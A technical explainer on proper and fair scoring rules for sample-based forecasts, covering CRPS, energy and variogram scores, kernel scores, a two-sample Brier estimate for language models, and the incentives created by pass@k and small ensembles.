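X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average over such draws. For the set 2, 4 and 9, the distances to the outcome are 3, 1 and 4, which average 2.67. The second average, over all nine ordered pairs of members, including each member paired with itself, is 28/9 = 3.11. Half of that is 1.56, so the score is 2.67 − 1.56 = 1.11, as before.

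The two forms can be compared one threshold at a time, because the distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of thresholds between them. If F is the forecast probability at a given threshold and s is the outcome's step there, a draw and the outcome fall on opposite sides with probability F(1 − s) + (1 − F)s, and two draws do so with probability 2F(1 − F). Subtracting half the second from the first leaves F² − 2Fs + s. Since s is 0 or 1, it equals its own square, so the result is (F − s)² and the two forms agree.

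The first term penalizes distance from the outcome. On its own it would reward a forecaster for reporting the median every time. The second term gives credit for spread. The three sets below all have a mean of 5:

| Members | Score if the outcome is 5 | Score if the outcome is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 7 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0.22 | 6.56 |
| 2, 4, 9 | 1.11 | 5.44 |

If the outcome is 12, the average distance to it is 7 for every set, so their scores differ only in the credit for spread. Without the factor of one half on this credit, a forecaster could push the score as far below zero as desired by putting a quarter of the draws absurdly low and a quarter absurdly high.

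Comparing every pair is slow for large sets, since 1,000 members make a million ordered pairs. *Ensemble forecasts*, part of the manual for the scoringrules software library, gives formulas that need far fewer steps because the members are sorted first.

The CRPS is also twice the integral of the quantile score over all levels from 0 to 1, as Bretherton, Bon and colleagues (2026) state in *Flexible Transformations for Bayesian Score Calibration*. In the example, the quantile is 2 for levels up to one third, 4 for levels up to two thirds, and 9 above that. These three ranges contribute 1/6, 1/6 and 2/9 to the integral, for a total of 5/9, and doubling that gives 10/9 again. (The scoringrules manual omits the factor of 2 from its integral, though not from its formula for samples.) For the CRPS, a sample set is therefore equivalent to a full list of quantiles.

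### Why the logarithmic score cannot use raw samples

The CRPS depends on distances, so it gives credit for probability near the outcome, not only at it. Du (2020) objects to this in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. Suppose a forecast for an outbreak spreads half its probability evenly between 0 and 40 hospital admissions and the other half evenly between 380 and 420. The CRPS is 96.7 if there are 20 admissions, in the middle of the lower range, but 91.7, a better score, if there are 210, which the forecast treats as impossible. Du shows that, for any given forecast, the CRPS is lowest when the outcome is at the median, however little probability the forecast puts there.

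This doesn't make the CRPS improper, because there will never be 210 admissions if the forecast is right. But it can affect comparisons between forecasts that are both wrong. In another of Du's examples, outcomes follow a bell curve, and one forecast is a curve twice as wide while another is half as wide. The expected CRPS is 0.66 for the wide forecast and 0.61 for the narrow one, while the expected logarithmic score is 1.74 for the wide forecast and 2.23 for the narrow one. Du recommends always reporting the logarithmic score too.

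The logarithmic score needs a probability density, which samples don't have until an evaluator smooths them into a curve. The choice of smoothing can greatly change the score. If the samples are 2, 4 and 9, the outcome is 5, and a bell curve is centred on each sample, the score is 8.63 with a standard deviation of 0.25, 2.50 with 1, and 2.44 with 3. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, warn that such approximations become less efficient when the outcome consists of many numbers, and that the results depend crucially on the method.

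### The energy score

The distance form of the CRPS extends easily to outcomes made of several numbers. Gneiting and Raftery's energy score replaces the absolute difference with the straight-line distance between two points, written ‖·‖:

ES = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β

The exponent β can be any number above 0 and below 2, and is usually 1.

Suppose each of two hospitals will have either 80 or 120 admissions next week, with equal probability. One forecaster thinks the two counts will rise and fall together, and reports the pairs (80, 80) and (120, 120). Another thinks the counts are independent, and reports all four combinations. Both hospitals turn out to have 120.

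| Forecast | CRPS for each hospital | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Together | 10 | 14.1 |
| Independent | 10 | 17.1 |

Both forecasts get the same CRPS for each hospital because they give each hospital the same distribution. Their energy scores differ because the energy score compares whole pairs. *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (Kanazawa, 2025) gives a visual example of the same problem, with three sets of 300 points that form clearly different patterns even though each coordinate has the same distribution in all three.

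The straight-line distance mixes units. If one coordinate is a temperature in degrees and another is a pressure in pascals, the pressure will dominate the score unless the evaluator rescales both first.

With an exponent of exactly 2, the spread cancels out and the score is the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast's mean. If the outcome is 5, the set 2, 4 and 9 gets a perfect score of zero, just like the set 5, 5, 5. The score is still proper but not strictly proper, and a language model that Shao and colleagues trained with this exponent failed completely. Above 2, the score is not even proper. With an exponent of 3, a forecaster who believes that the outcome will be −1 or 1 with equal probability expects a score of 2 from reporting that belief and a better score of 1 from always reporting 0. Ziel and Berk note that small exponents are useful when extreme outcomes are so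 common that the average distance is infinite.

### Does the energy score detect wrong dependence?

Strict propriety guarantees that a forecast with the wrong dependence between variables has a worse expected energy score than the true distribution, but the gap can be small. In 2013, Pinson and Tastu studied pairs of variables that each followed a bell curve, with forecasts that were right about each variable but wrong about the correlation. Alexander and colleagues report that the energy score changed by only 7% even in the worst case, where the forecast assumed no correlation between perfectly correlated variables. With a standard deviation of 1 for each variable, the expected score is about 0.80 for the true distribution and 0.86 for the mistaken one, so most of the score comes from uncertainty that no forecaster could remove.

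Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 as a response. It compares the differences between variables instead of the variables themselves:

VS = Σ w_ij (E|X_i − X_j|^p − |y_i − y_j|^p)²

The sum runs over all pairs of variables i and j, w_ij is the weight for each pair, and p is usually 0.5 or 1. In the hospital example, the two hospitals had the same number of admissions, so the observed difference is zero. The forecast that they move together also always has a difference of zero, so it scores 0. The independent forecast has a difference of 40 half the time. With p = 0.5 and weights of 1, the average is ½√40 = 3.16, its square is 10, and counting the pair in both orders gives a score of 20.

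A forecast can get a perfect variogram score while being wrong about every variable, because adding the same amount to every variable leaves the differences between them unchanged. For example, a forecast of (1,080, 1,080) and (1,120, 1,120) would also score 0. The variogram score is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

Ziel and Berk reran the 2013 study and disputed its conclusion. They found the same small percentage changes but argued that percentages are the wrong measure, because adding 100 to every score would make all the percentages tiny without changing which forecast scores best. They instead compared the gap between scores with its random variation, using the Diebold–Mariano test. The test statistic is the average difference between two forecasts' scores divided by the standard error of that average, and values beyond about 2 are conventionally considered significant. They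 simulated 512 outcomes, with 16,384 draws for each forecast. For comparison, they included the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's means, variances and correlations and is equivalent to the logarithmic score for bell curves.

| Score | Change when a correlation of −0.8 is forecast as 0.3 | Forecast correlations with a test statistic of about 4 or more, when the truth is 0 |
|---|---|---|
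| Energy | 5% | −0.5 or lower, 0.4 or higher |
| Variogram | 25% | −0.5 or lower, 0.6 or higher |
| Dawid–Sebastiani | 175% | −0.4 or lower, 0.4 or higher |

By this test the energy score was almost as good as the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which had the advantage of assuming bell curves, and somewhat better than the variogram score. The variogram score did better when the true correlation was high. In a second simulation with a true correlation of 0.71, the energy score detected errors in the mean, the variance and the correlation, but the variogram score did not detect those in the mean. Ziel and Berk also designed scores that multiply a separate measure of dependence by the average CRPS. The version based on the energy score produced larger percentage changes than the plain energy score but weaker test results, which supports their point about percentages.

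Alexander and colleagues reached a different conclusion with more realistic data. They used daily commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates from 1991 to 2018, with eight variables in each data set. They fitted eight forecasting models, used each in turn to generate the "true" values for the next day, and checked how well the scores distinguished the true model from the others. The variogram score with p = 0.5 did best overall, ahead of the energy score and of variogram scores with p = 1 and p = 2.

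The two studies differ in the number of variables, the kinds of error and the measures of success, so they don't directly contradict each other. Ziel and Berk's 16,384 draws are also far more than most forecasters produce. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) created 19 types of forecasting error and tested how often five common scores could distinguish the wrong forecast from the true distribution, varying the number of variables, outcomes and samples. Under realistic conditions, the scores generally failed to detect some basic errors. To illustrate the consequences of a forecasting error, they describe the manager of a network of solar plants who must promise a certain amount of electricity a day ahead. If the forecast ignores that neighbouring plants are cloudy at the same time, the manager may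 run only plants in one area and fall far short of the promise.

Researchers now often report both scores. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) does so for weather forecasts and adds several separate calibration checks. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) warns against using the variogram score alone because it can miss simple biases. The variogram score also becomes noisy when it includes many weakly related pairs, so *STIPP* (2026), which forecasts weather at stations in the French Alps, computes it on groups of five neighbouring stations. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) fits models of how drivers follow the car ahead. If the two scores favour different parameter values, it treats this as evidence that the model is wrong about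 how random disturbances carry over from one moment to the next.

### Kernel scores and the maximum mean discrepancy

The same recipe works with other measures of difference. Let ρ(x, x′) be a number that says how different two outcomes are, with ρ(x, x) = 0. The score is

E ρ(X, y) − ½ E ρ(X, X′).

Suppose the forecaster reports P while outcomes really follow Q, and let Y and Y′ be independent draws from Q. The expected score exceeds that of an honest report by

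E ρ(X, Y) − ½ E ρ(X, X′) − ½ E ρ(Y, Y′).

The score is proper if this quantity is never negative, meaning that the average difference between draws from two distributions is at least as large as the average of the differences within each. Absolute and straight-line distances meet this condition, but the cube of the distance does not, which is why an exponent of 3 failed above.

Scores of this kind are kernel scores. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two outcomes are. The scoringrules manual shows how to convert a difference ρ into a kernel. The CRPS, the energy score and the variogram score are all kernel scores. With a bell-shaped kernel, similarity drops quickly towards zero as outcomes get further apart, so the score penalizes all distant misses about equally.

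Twice the excess above is the square of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which machine-learning researchers use to test whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. Estimating the MMD requires several samples from each distribution. Someone scoring a forecast has only one draw from Q, such as tomorrow's actual weather, and so cannot estimate the average difference between two outcomes, E ρ(Y, Y′). But that term is the same for every forecaster, so it can be left out. This gives the kernel score, which needs only one outcome and on average ranks forecasters in the same order as the squared MMD.

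### Scoring words with two samples

Kernel scores can be used when outcomes are words or categories rather than numbers. The simplest ρ is then 0 if two answers are identical and 1 if they differ. With this ρ, the kernel score is half of Brier's original score, which is the sum, over all possible answers, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if that answer occurred, 0 if not).

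Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, used this to evaluate a language model that produces several tokens at once and can't calculate the probability of what it produces. They write the Brier score so that higher is better:

2P(y) − Σ P(x)²

Brier's original score is one minus the quantity 2P(y) − Σ P(x)², where P(y) is the probability that the model gives to the actual text y, and the sum runs over every possible text x. This quantity can be estimated from two independent samples. Each sample matches y with probability P(y), so the expected number of matches is 2P(y). The two samples match each other with probability Σ P(x)², because both have to be the same x. An unbiased estimate is therefore the number of samples that match y, minus 1 if the samples match each other.

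| The two samples | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Both match the outcome | 1 |
| Exactly one matches the outcome | 1 |
| Neither matches, and they differ | 0 |
| Neither matches, and they are identical | −1 |

The estimate is lowest when both samples give the same wrong answer. The model from the first section dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1869 with probability 70% and to 1859 with probability 30%. At least one of two samples is right 91% of the time, and both are 1859 the other 9% of the time. The average estimate is therefore 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82, which equals 2 × 0.7 − (0.49 + 0.09).

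Scoring samples only by how often they match the outcome would encourage overconfidence. If the probabilities of two answers are 70% and 30%, a model that always gives the likelier answer matches the outcome 70% of the time, while a model that gives each answer at its true probability matches 58% of the time. The Brier estimate gives the second model the higher average score, 0.58 versus 0.40.

Two samples are enough for an unbiased estimate of the Brier score because the score is quadratic in the probabilities. Any estimate from a fixed number of independent draws has an expected value that is a polynomial in those probabilities, and the logarithm is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of draws gives an unbiased estimate of the logarithmic score. The two samples must be independent. If a model lists two answers in one reply and avoids repeating itself, the samples never match and the penalty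 for matching disappears.

Shao and colleagues turned the estimate into a measure called BrierLM. They compute the estimate for the next one, two, three and four tokens, counting a match only if the whole sequence is identical. BrierLM is the geometric mean of the four results, scaled to a maximum of 100.

To test BrierLM, they trained conventional language models, for which they could also calculate cross-entropy, the average logarithmic score of the actual next token. The models in their main comparison had 281, 465 and 849 million parameters. They trained the models on the Pile, a large text collection, and tested them on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. Across models and stages of training, BrierLM and cross-entropy had a correlation of −0.966, and the correlation between their rankings was −0.991. The correlations are negative because better models have a higher BrierLM but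 a lower cross-entropy. This is good evidence that BrierLM can track the progress of small models predicting a few tokens of text, but not that the estimate works as well for complete answers to questions.

Brier scores may be hard to use on longer text because exact matches become rare. For one version of the new model, the score on the 100-point scale was 21.8 for one token, 6.9 for two, 2.6 for three and 1.3 for four. A paragraph would have almost no exact matches, so nearly every model would score close to zero.

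### Choosing a distance for free text

Scoring free text requires a measure of difference that treats two answers as the same when they differ only in wording. If the answer is a number or a date, the evaluator can extract it and use the CRPS. Exact matching treats 1868 and 1200 as equally wrong dates for the opening of the canal, whereas the CRPS takes into account how many years off each one is. Seven samples of 1869, the correct year, and three of 1859 give a CRPS of 0.9 years.

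An evaluator can sort other short answers into groups by meaning and treat answers in the same group as identical. The score is then a proper score for the distribution over meanings, and wording has no effect. The groups must not overlap. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 1859 and 1869, and another language model, acting as judge, accepts "around the 1860s" as a match for either. With ρ equal to 0 for a match and 1 otherwise, honestly sampling the two years has an expected score of 0.25, but always giving the vague answer has a perfect score of 0. The evaluator can prevent this by assigning every answer to exactly one group and giving vague answers their own group.

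Edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, does not give a proper score. The strings "a", "bb" and "aba" are each two edits from one another, but each is only one edit from both "ab" and "ba". A forecaster who believes that the answer is "a", "bb" or "aba" with equal probability expects a score of 0.67 for reporting that belief. Reporting "ab" and "ba" with equal probability gives a better expected score of 0.5, even though the forecaster is certain that neither is the answer.

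Another option is to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text, and compute the energy score on those lists. The score is proper whichever network the evaluator uses, because straight-line distance meets the condition above. It is strictly proper only for the distribution of embeddings, so it cannot distinguish two texts that have the same embedding. A more common problem is that distances between embeddings may not reflect what matters to the user. "The drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" share most of their words and may have similar embeddings. The size of the score also depends on the network, so Shao and colleagues considered it unsuitable for evaluation and developed BrierLM instead, although they trained their model with an energy score on this kind of representation.

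For short factual answers, sorting the answers into non-overlapping groups is safer because anyone can inspect the groups and see why two answers count as the same. Embeddings are more useful for long texts, where exact agreement is too rare to measure. Comparisons between models are meaningful only if the same network embeds every model's answers, and a ranking that changes with the network is weak evidence about the models.

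## How does the number of samples change what the score rewards?

A plug-in score treats the sample set as the whole forecast. If the set is small, a forecaster can usually improve its expected score by sampling from a narrower distribution than the one it believes. The effect is strongest when the set has only one sample.

### A single sample

Suppose an event has a probability of 1/4, and each forecast is a single "yes" or "no". The Brier score is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A forecaster who always says "no" is wrong a quarter of the time, so the expected score is 1/4. A forecaster who samples honestly says "yes" at random a quarter of the time. This gives a false "yes" with probability 1/4 × 3/4 and a false "no" with probability 3/4 × 1/4, so the expected score is 3/8, which is worse.

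*Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) gives this example and shows that no other score would solve the problem. Under any score, choosing between "yes" and "no" at random gives an expected score that is an average of the expected scores for the two answers, so it can't beat the better answer. An honest draw can therefore be optimal only if both answers have the same expected score. For this to hold for every belief between 0% and 100%, "yes" and "no" must score the same as each other both when the event happens and when it doesn't, which means the score doesn't depend on the forecast.

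Grading a language model on whether its single answer is right has the same problem. If the model assigns probabilities of 70% and 30% to two answers, always giving the likelier one is right 70% of the time, while sampling answers according to those probabilities is right 58% of the time. *SanSi* (2026) notes that such grading trains the model's answer but not its probability.

Averaging the accuracy of many answers doesn't change this, because each answer is still graded separately. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports accuracy averaged over 32 answers per question for models trained by reinforcement learning on correctness. It also reports the entropy of the final answers, which is zero if a model always gives the same answer and rises as the answers spread out.

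| Model | Accuracy before and after training | Answer entropy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 54.5% → 65.4% | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 1.61 → 0.61 |

Some of this concentration comes from learning, since answers that are right more often also agree more often. For a question with one right answer, concentration is also useful to someone who wants only the answer. But rewarding accuracy does not encourage a model to keep producing its second choice as often as that choice is likely to be right, so the model's answer frequencies may overstate its certainty. Token probabilities would not have revealed the change, because the average entropy of individual tokens rose in both models.

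### Plug-in scores on small sets

With more members, the plug-in Brier score still favours overconfidence, but less. Let q be the true probability of an event, p the probability with which each member independently says "yes", and M the number of members. The share of members saying "yes" is p on average, but it varies by chance from one set to the next, with variance p(1 − p)/M. The expected score is

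(p − q)² + q(1 − q) + p(1 − p)/M.

The first two terms are the expected Brier score of a forecaster who states p outright. The third is an extra charge for the randomness of the set, and it shrinks as p moves towards 0 or 1. With two or more members, the best p is

(Mq − ½)/(M − 1),

or the nearest possible probability if this falls below 0 or above 1. It equals q only when q is 0, ½ or 1.

The plug-in CRPS has the same flaw. Ferro considers outcomes drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and members drawn from one with the same centre but a different spread.

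| Members | Spread with the best plug-in CRPS (truth: 1) | Probability with the best plug-in Brier score (truth: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 17% |
| 8 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 24.5% |

The rows for two, four and eight members are Ferro's, and the others follow from the same calculation. With two members, narrowing the spread from 1 to 0.38 improves the expected CRPS from 0.85 to 0.75. With 50 members, the best-scoring spread improves the expected CRPS by less than 0.1%, so a forecaster gains little from overconfidence.

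Rare events are an exception, because the formula gives a best p of zero whenever q is below 1/(2M). A forecaster with 50 members who wants the best plug-in Brier score would always leave out an event with a probability of 0.9%, even though an honest set would include it about a third of the time. Someone who relies on the members to reveal unlikely disasters would then get no warning.

### Fair scores

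Ferro calls a score fair if its expected value is best when the members come from the same distribution as the outcome. The expectation is over both the outcome and the random draw of the members. The definition assumes that the members are independent draws, so forecasters may still be able to game a fair score by choosing their members deliberately.

To correct the Brier score, consider an event that doesn't happen. A forecaster who states a probability p has a score of p², which is also the probability that two independent members both say "yes". If k of the M members say "yes", the plug-in score estimates p² as k²/M². That is the share of "yes" pairs among all M² ordered pairs of members, including M pairs in which a member is matched with itself. A member always agrees with itself, so the estimate is too high on average. Leaving out those pairs gives

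k(k − 1) / (M(M − 1)).

If the event happens, the M − k "no" members are wrong, so M − k replaces k in the formula. The fair Brier score is therefore the share of pairs of different members in which both are wrong. Ferro writes it equivalently as the plug-in score minus k(M − k)/(M²(M − 1)). The fair score's expected value is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), the same as for a stated probability, whatever the number of members. In the example with a true probability of 25%, the expected fair score is 0.19 for two honest members and 0.25 for two members that are always "no".

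This score doesn't penalize a single wrong member, because it penalizes only pairs in which both members are wrong. Ferro shows that any fair score for yes-or-no events must have this property. When an event is very unlikely, an honestly drawn set will occasionally contain a single "yes", nearly always when the event doesn't happen. If the score penalized that "yes", a forecaster could avoid the penalty by never sampling the event.

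If a perfect set must score 0, a completely wrong set must score 1, and the score must treat "yes" and "no" alike, then the fair Brier score is the only fair score for sets of two or three members. For sets of four, there is a family of fair scores that meet these conditions. In each, a set with two wrong members scores a, where a is between 0 and 1/4, and a set with three wrong members scores 1 − 3a. The fair Brier score is the one with a = 1/6.

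### The fair CRPS

The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, so using the fair Brier score at each threshold gives a fair CRPS. In terms of distances, it is

(1/M) Σ |x_i − y| − 1/(2M(M − 1)) Σ |x_i − x_j|,

where the x_i are the members, y is the outcome and the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of members. The plug-in CRPS divides the second sum by 2M² instead. It gives too little credit for spread because it averages in M distances of zero, one from each member to itself.

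For the members 2, 4 and 9 and an outcome of 5, the average distance to the outcome is 2.67. The distances between members are 2, 5 and 7, which average 4.67, and half of that is 2.33. The fair CRPS is 2.67 − 2.33 = 0.33, compared with a plug-in CRPS of 1.11. The difference can be traced threshold by threshold:

| Thresholds | Members on the wrong side | Plug-in contribution | Fair contribution |
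|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 4 to 5 | 2 of 3 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 5 to 9 | 1 of 3 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.11 | 0.33 |

The member at 9 could move to 900 without changing the fair score for this outcome. An honest set will occasionally include an extreme value. If a forecaster samples extreme values too often, the score penalizes this when two members fall in the same extreme range. This leniency can cause problems in training, so some developers use an "almost fair" blend of the two scores, described in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026).

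The correction also works for the energy score and for text. Shao and colleagues do not compare a sample with itself in their two-sample Brier estimate. They train their model with an energy score, for which they compare eight samples with each other and divide by 8 × 7 instead of 8².

### Comparing sets of different sizes

Suppose one weather centre runs 10 members and another runs 50. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, show that the expected plug-in CRPS of a set with M members is

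C + D/(2M).

Here C is the expected score with infinitely many members, and D is the average distance between two different members. The second term doesn't depend on the outcomes, so a larger set scores better even if the underlying forecasts are no better. For a reliable system, whose members and outcomes come from the same distribution, the plug-in CRPS averages (1 + 1/M) times C. The same system therefore looks about 8% worse with 10 members than with 50.

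The fair CRPS estimates C without bias from any set of at least two independent members. Adding D/(2N), with D estimated from the same set, estimates the system's expected plug-in score with N members. For the set 2, 4 and 9, the estimate for ten members is 0.33 + 4.67/20 = 0.57. A weather centre can use this to judge whether a larger ensemble would be worth running.

The size effect also matters when comparing sample sets with stated probabilities. Suppose rain falls on 25% of days. A forecaster who states 25% every day has an expected Brier score of 0.19. If the forecaster instead reports five samples drawn at random with that probability, the expected plug-in score rises to 0.225, although the underlying belief is the same. Ferro and colleagues describe how a small ensemble with some real skill can therefore appear worse than a constant forecast of the long-run frequency.

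Several recent weather studies use fair scores for this reason. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) uses the fair CRPS to compare ensembles of different sizes, and *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) reports fair versions of the CRPS, the energy score and the Brier score.

Giving every system the same number of members is a weaker remedy. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) compares a 90-member generative model with a four-member conventional model. In one comparison it scores random four-member subsets of the generative model's forecasts, but it notes that the plug-in score remains biased because the bias depends on each forecast's spread. In Ferro's bell-curve example with four members, an honest forecast with a spread of 1 has an expected plug-in CRPS of 0.71, worse than the 0.68 of an overconfident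 forecast with a spread of 0.63. The fair CRPS reverses the order, with 0.56 for the honest forecast and 0.59 for the overconfident one.

A plug-in score is the right choice for some purposes. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), the paper on Google's latest global weather model, uses the fair CRPS with two samples in training but mostly the plug-in CRPS in evaluation. One reason it gives is that the plug-in score reflects the forecasts users receive, rather than those of an infinite ensemble. If a user will treat ten members as the full list of possibilities, the gaps between them are a defect of the forecast. The fair score instead measures the quality of the system that produced the members. With about 50 members, the two scores differ little.

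### The cost in noise

A fair score is correct on average, but it is noisy when computed from few samples. For example, if an honest forecaster predicts an event with a 25% probability, two samples always give a fair Brier score of 0 or 1, whereas stating 25% gives 0.06 or 0.56. The table shows how many more forecasts an evaluator needs with samples to estimate the average score as precisely as with stated probabilities.

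| Members | Forecasts needed, relative to stating 25% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 times as many |
| 4 | 1.9 times as many |
| 8 | 1.4 times as many |

Most of the noise comes from having few members rather than from the correction. With two members, the plug-in score has 2.8 times the variance of the score for a stated probability, and the fair score has 3.3 times.

*Predictive verification for the design of partially exchangeable multi-model ensembles* (2019) measured how using fewer members affects score comparisons, using European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) temperature forecasts for the northern hemisphere in summer 2016. It compared an ensemble of 50 high-resolution members with four alternatives that contained up to 200 low-resolution members, which needed less computation. With the full ensembles, 85% of the differences in CRPS were statistically significant. Estimating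 the same differences from small subsets, with a correction for ensemble size, lowered the share to 83% with eight members of each type, 78% with four and 57% with two.

Using eight members of each type cut computation to about a tenth, and the estimated differences had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the full ensembles. Cutting computation by the same amount by testing on fewer days gave a less reliable ranking. When computing time was limited, it was therefore better to reduce the number of members than the number of days.

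### When members are not independent

Fair scores estimate the right spread only if the members are independent. If all the members are copies of one draw, the set contains only one sample, and no useful fair score exists. Ferro gives a corrected Brier score for members with a known correlation, but proves that no single useful score is fair for every kind of dependence. Forecasters rarely say how their members depend on one another, and estimating the dependence from the same set would make the score unfair again. Ferro suggests scoring the set the way people will use it, for example as a random sample if they will treat it as one.

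Some forecasters correct an ensemble by adjusting its mean and then stretching or shrinking each member's distance from that mean. The corrected members all depend on the same mean, so they are no longer independent. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, works out which correction gives the best fair CRPS. If the original forecasts are already reliable and half of the variation in the weather is predictable, Roberts's formulas show that the fair CRPS for three members is best when the correction multiplies the distances by about 2.4, which makes the forecasts far too wide. With nine members the best factor is about 1.3. The plug-in CRPS is best at 0.97 with three members and 0.99 with nine, so it distorts the spread less than the fair CRPS in this setting.

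Combining several models also breaks the assumption. The members in *WeatherNext 3* come from separately trained copies of the model, which the paper gives as its other reason for using the plug-in score. *Sonny-ENS* takes 17 members from each of three trained models and uses the fair score anyway. The choice of score probably matters little with 51 members but could matter with three or four.

### Counting a question as solved if any answer is right

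Programmers often let a language model attempt a problem several times and keep any answer that passes an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a computer program. The matching measure, pass@k, counts a question as solved if at least one of k independent answers is right. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance of solving the question is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Evaluators usually draw more than k answers and compute the share of all groups of k different answers that contain at least one right answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), for example, draws 256 answers to each problem. If 3 of 10 answers are right and k is 2, then 21 of the 45 pairs contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 24/45, or 53%. Putting 30% into the formula would give 51%, and estimates made that way are too low on average. Counting groups avoids this bias because, like the fair Brier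 score, it never pairs an answer with itself.

For a question with only two possible answers, pass@2 is exactly one minus the fair Brier score, because both depend on the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong. It therefore rewards a model for sampling the two answers at its true beliefs. This breaks down with three possible answers. Suppose a model believes that answers A, B and C are right with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and samples them at rates a, b and c. The probability that two samples both miss the right answer is

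0.6(1 − a)² + 0.3(1 − b)² + 0.1(1 − c)².

With two samples, raising an answer's rate slightly reduces the chance that both are wrong, in proportion to the belief in that answer times one minus its current rate. At the best rates, every answer in use offers the same gain. Suppose the model's beliefs are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. With rates of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, the gains are 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 and 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. C offers only 0.1 even at a rate of zero, so the model should never give it. These rates solve the question 70% of the time, while honest sampling solves it 67.6% of the time.

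| Answers allowed (k) | Best rates for A, B and C | Solved at the best rates | Solved with honest sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 60% | 46% |
| 2 | 67%, 33%, 0% | 70% | 68% |
| 4 | 51%, 38%, 11% | 86% | 85% |
| 10 | 39%, 35%, 26% | 99% | 96% |

The best rates are more concentrated than the beliefs of 60%, 30% and 10% when the model gets few attempts. They become flatter than the beliefs with many attempts, because more copies of A add little once A is almost sure to appear. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) prove bounds that show the same pattern in general in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. A model that does well on pass@k may therefore give answers at frequencies that overstate or understate its confidence, depending on k.

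The choice of k, the number of attempts, can also reverse a ranking of models. Chen and colleagues give an example with two questions. One model always gets the first right and the second wrong, so it solves 50% however many attempts it has. Another has a 10% chance of being right on each attempt at either question, so it solves 10% on average with one attempt but overtakes the first model with seven.

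They also found a reversal within a single model, Llama-3-8B. They used the logarithmic score to train it on 12,000 mathematics problems, which it answered without written reasoning, and tested it on 500 others after each pass through the training data.

| Passes through the training data | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
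| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Accuracy on a single attempt rose with every training pass, but the model became overconfident and often repeated the same wrong answers, so extra attempts helped less. The logarithmic score is proper, but repeated training on the same solved problems rewards near-certainty about those answers. That confidence carried over to new problems the model could not solve.

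Training on pass@k counteracts some of this. According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the pressure towards right answers is proportional to k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's chance of getting a single answer right. For k = 4, the pressure is 2.9 times as strong as under single-answer grading when p is 10%, but only half as strong when p is 50%. Training therefore pushes the model less towards certainty on questions it already solves fairly often.

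Pass@k also doesn't depend on how a model's wrong answers are distributed, as *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out. Suppose two models are each right 40% of the time. One gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and the other gives six different wrong answers 10% of the time each. Each model has a 92% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. But a user who can't check answers automatically and picks the most frequent of many will usually be wrong with the first model and right with the second. The two-sample Brier estimate penalizes two identical wrong answers but not two different ones, so its expected value is 0.28 for the first model and 0.58 for the second.

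## How can samples be chosen to improve a score without better knowledge?

A fair score removes the advantage of sampling from too narrow a distribution, but only if the members are independent draws. A forecaster who can pick the members, or let them influence one another, can improve the score further without knowing anything more about the outcome. The best members under the plug-in CRPS are evenly spaced quantiles, which can be a useful report. The fair CRPS instead rewards including the most extreme values possible, so a two-member set can score perfectly while giving the reader almost no information.

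### Why no score makes random sampling the best choice

In *Three recommendations for evaluating climate predictions*, Fricker, Ferro and Stephenson (2013) point out that no score can make a random sample the best report for a forecaster who controls the members. Given any score and any belief about the outcome, each set of members the forecaster could report has an expected score. Random sampling picks one of these sets by chance, so its expected score is an average over the sets. At least one set must have an expected score as good as this average or better, and the forecaster can work out which one and report it every time.

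Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 25% and has to report two members, each "yes" or "no".

| Members | Chance under honest sampling | Expected plug-in Brier score | Expected fair Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | 56% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One of each | 38% | 0.25 | 0 |
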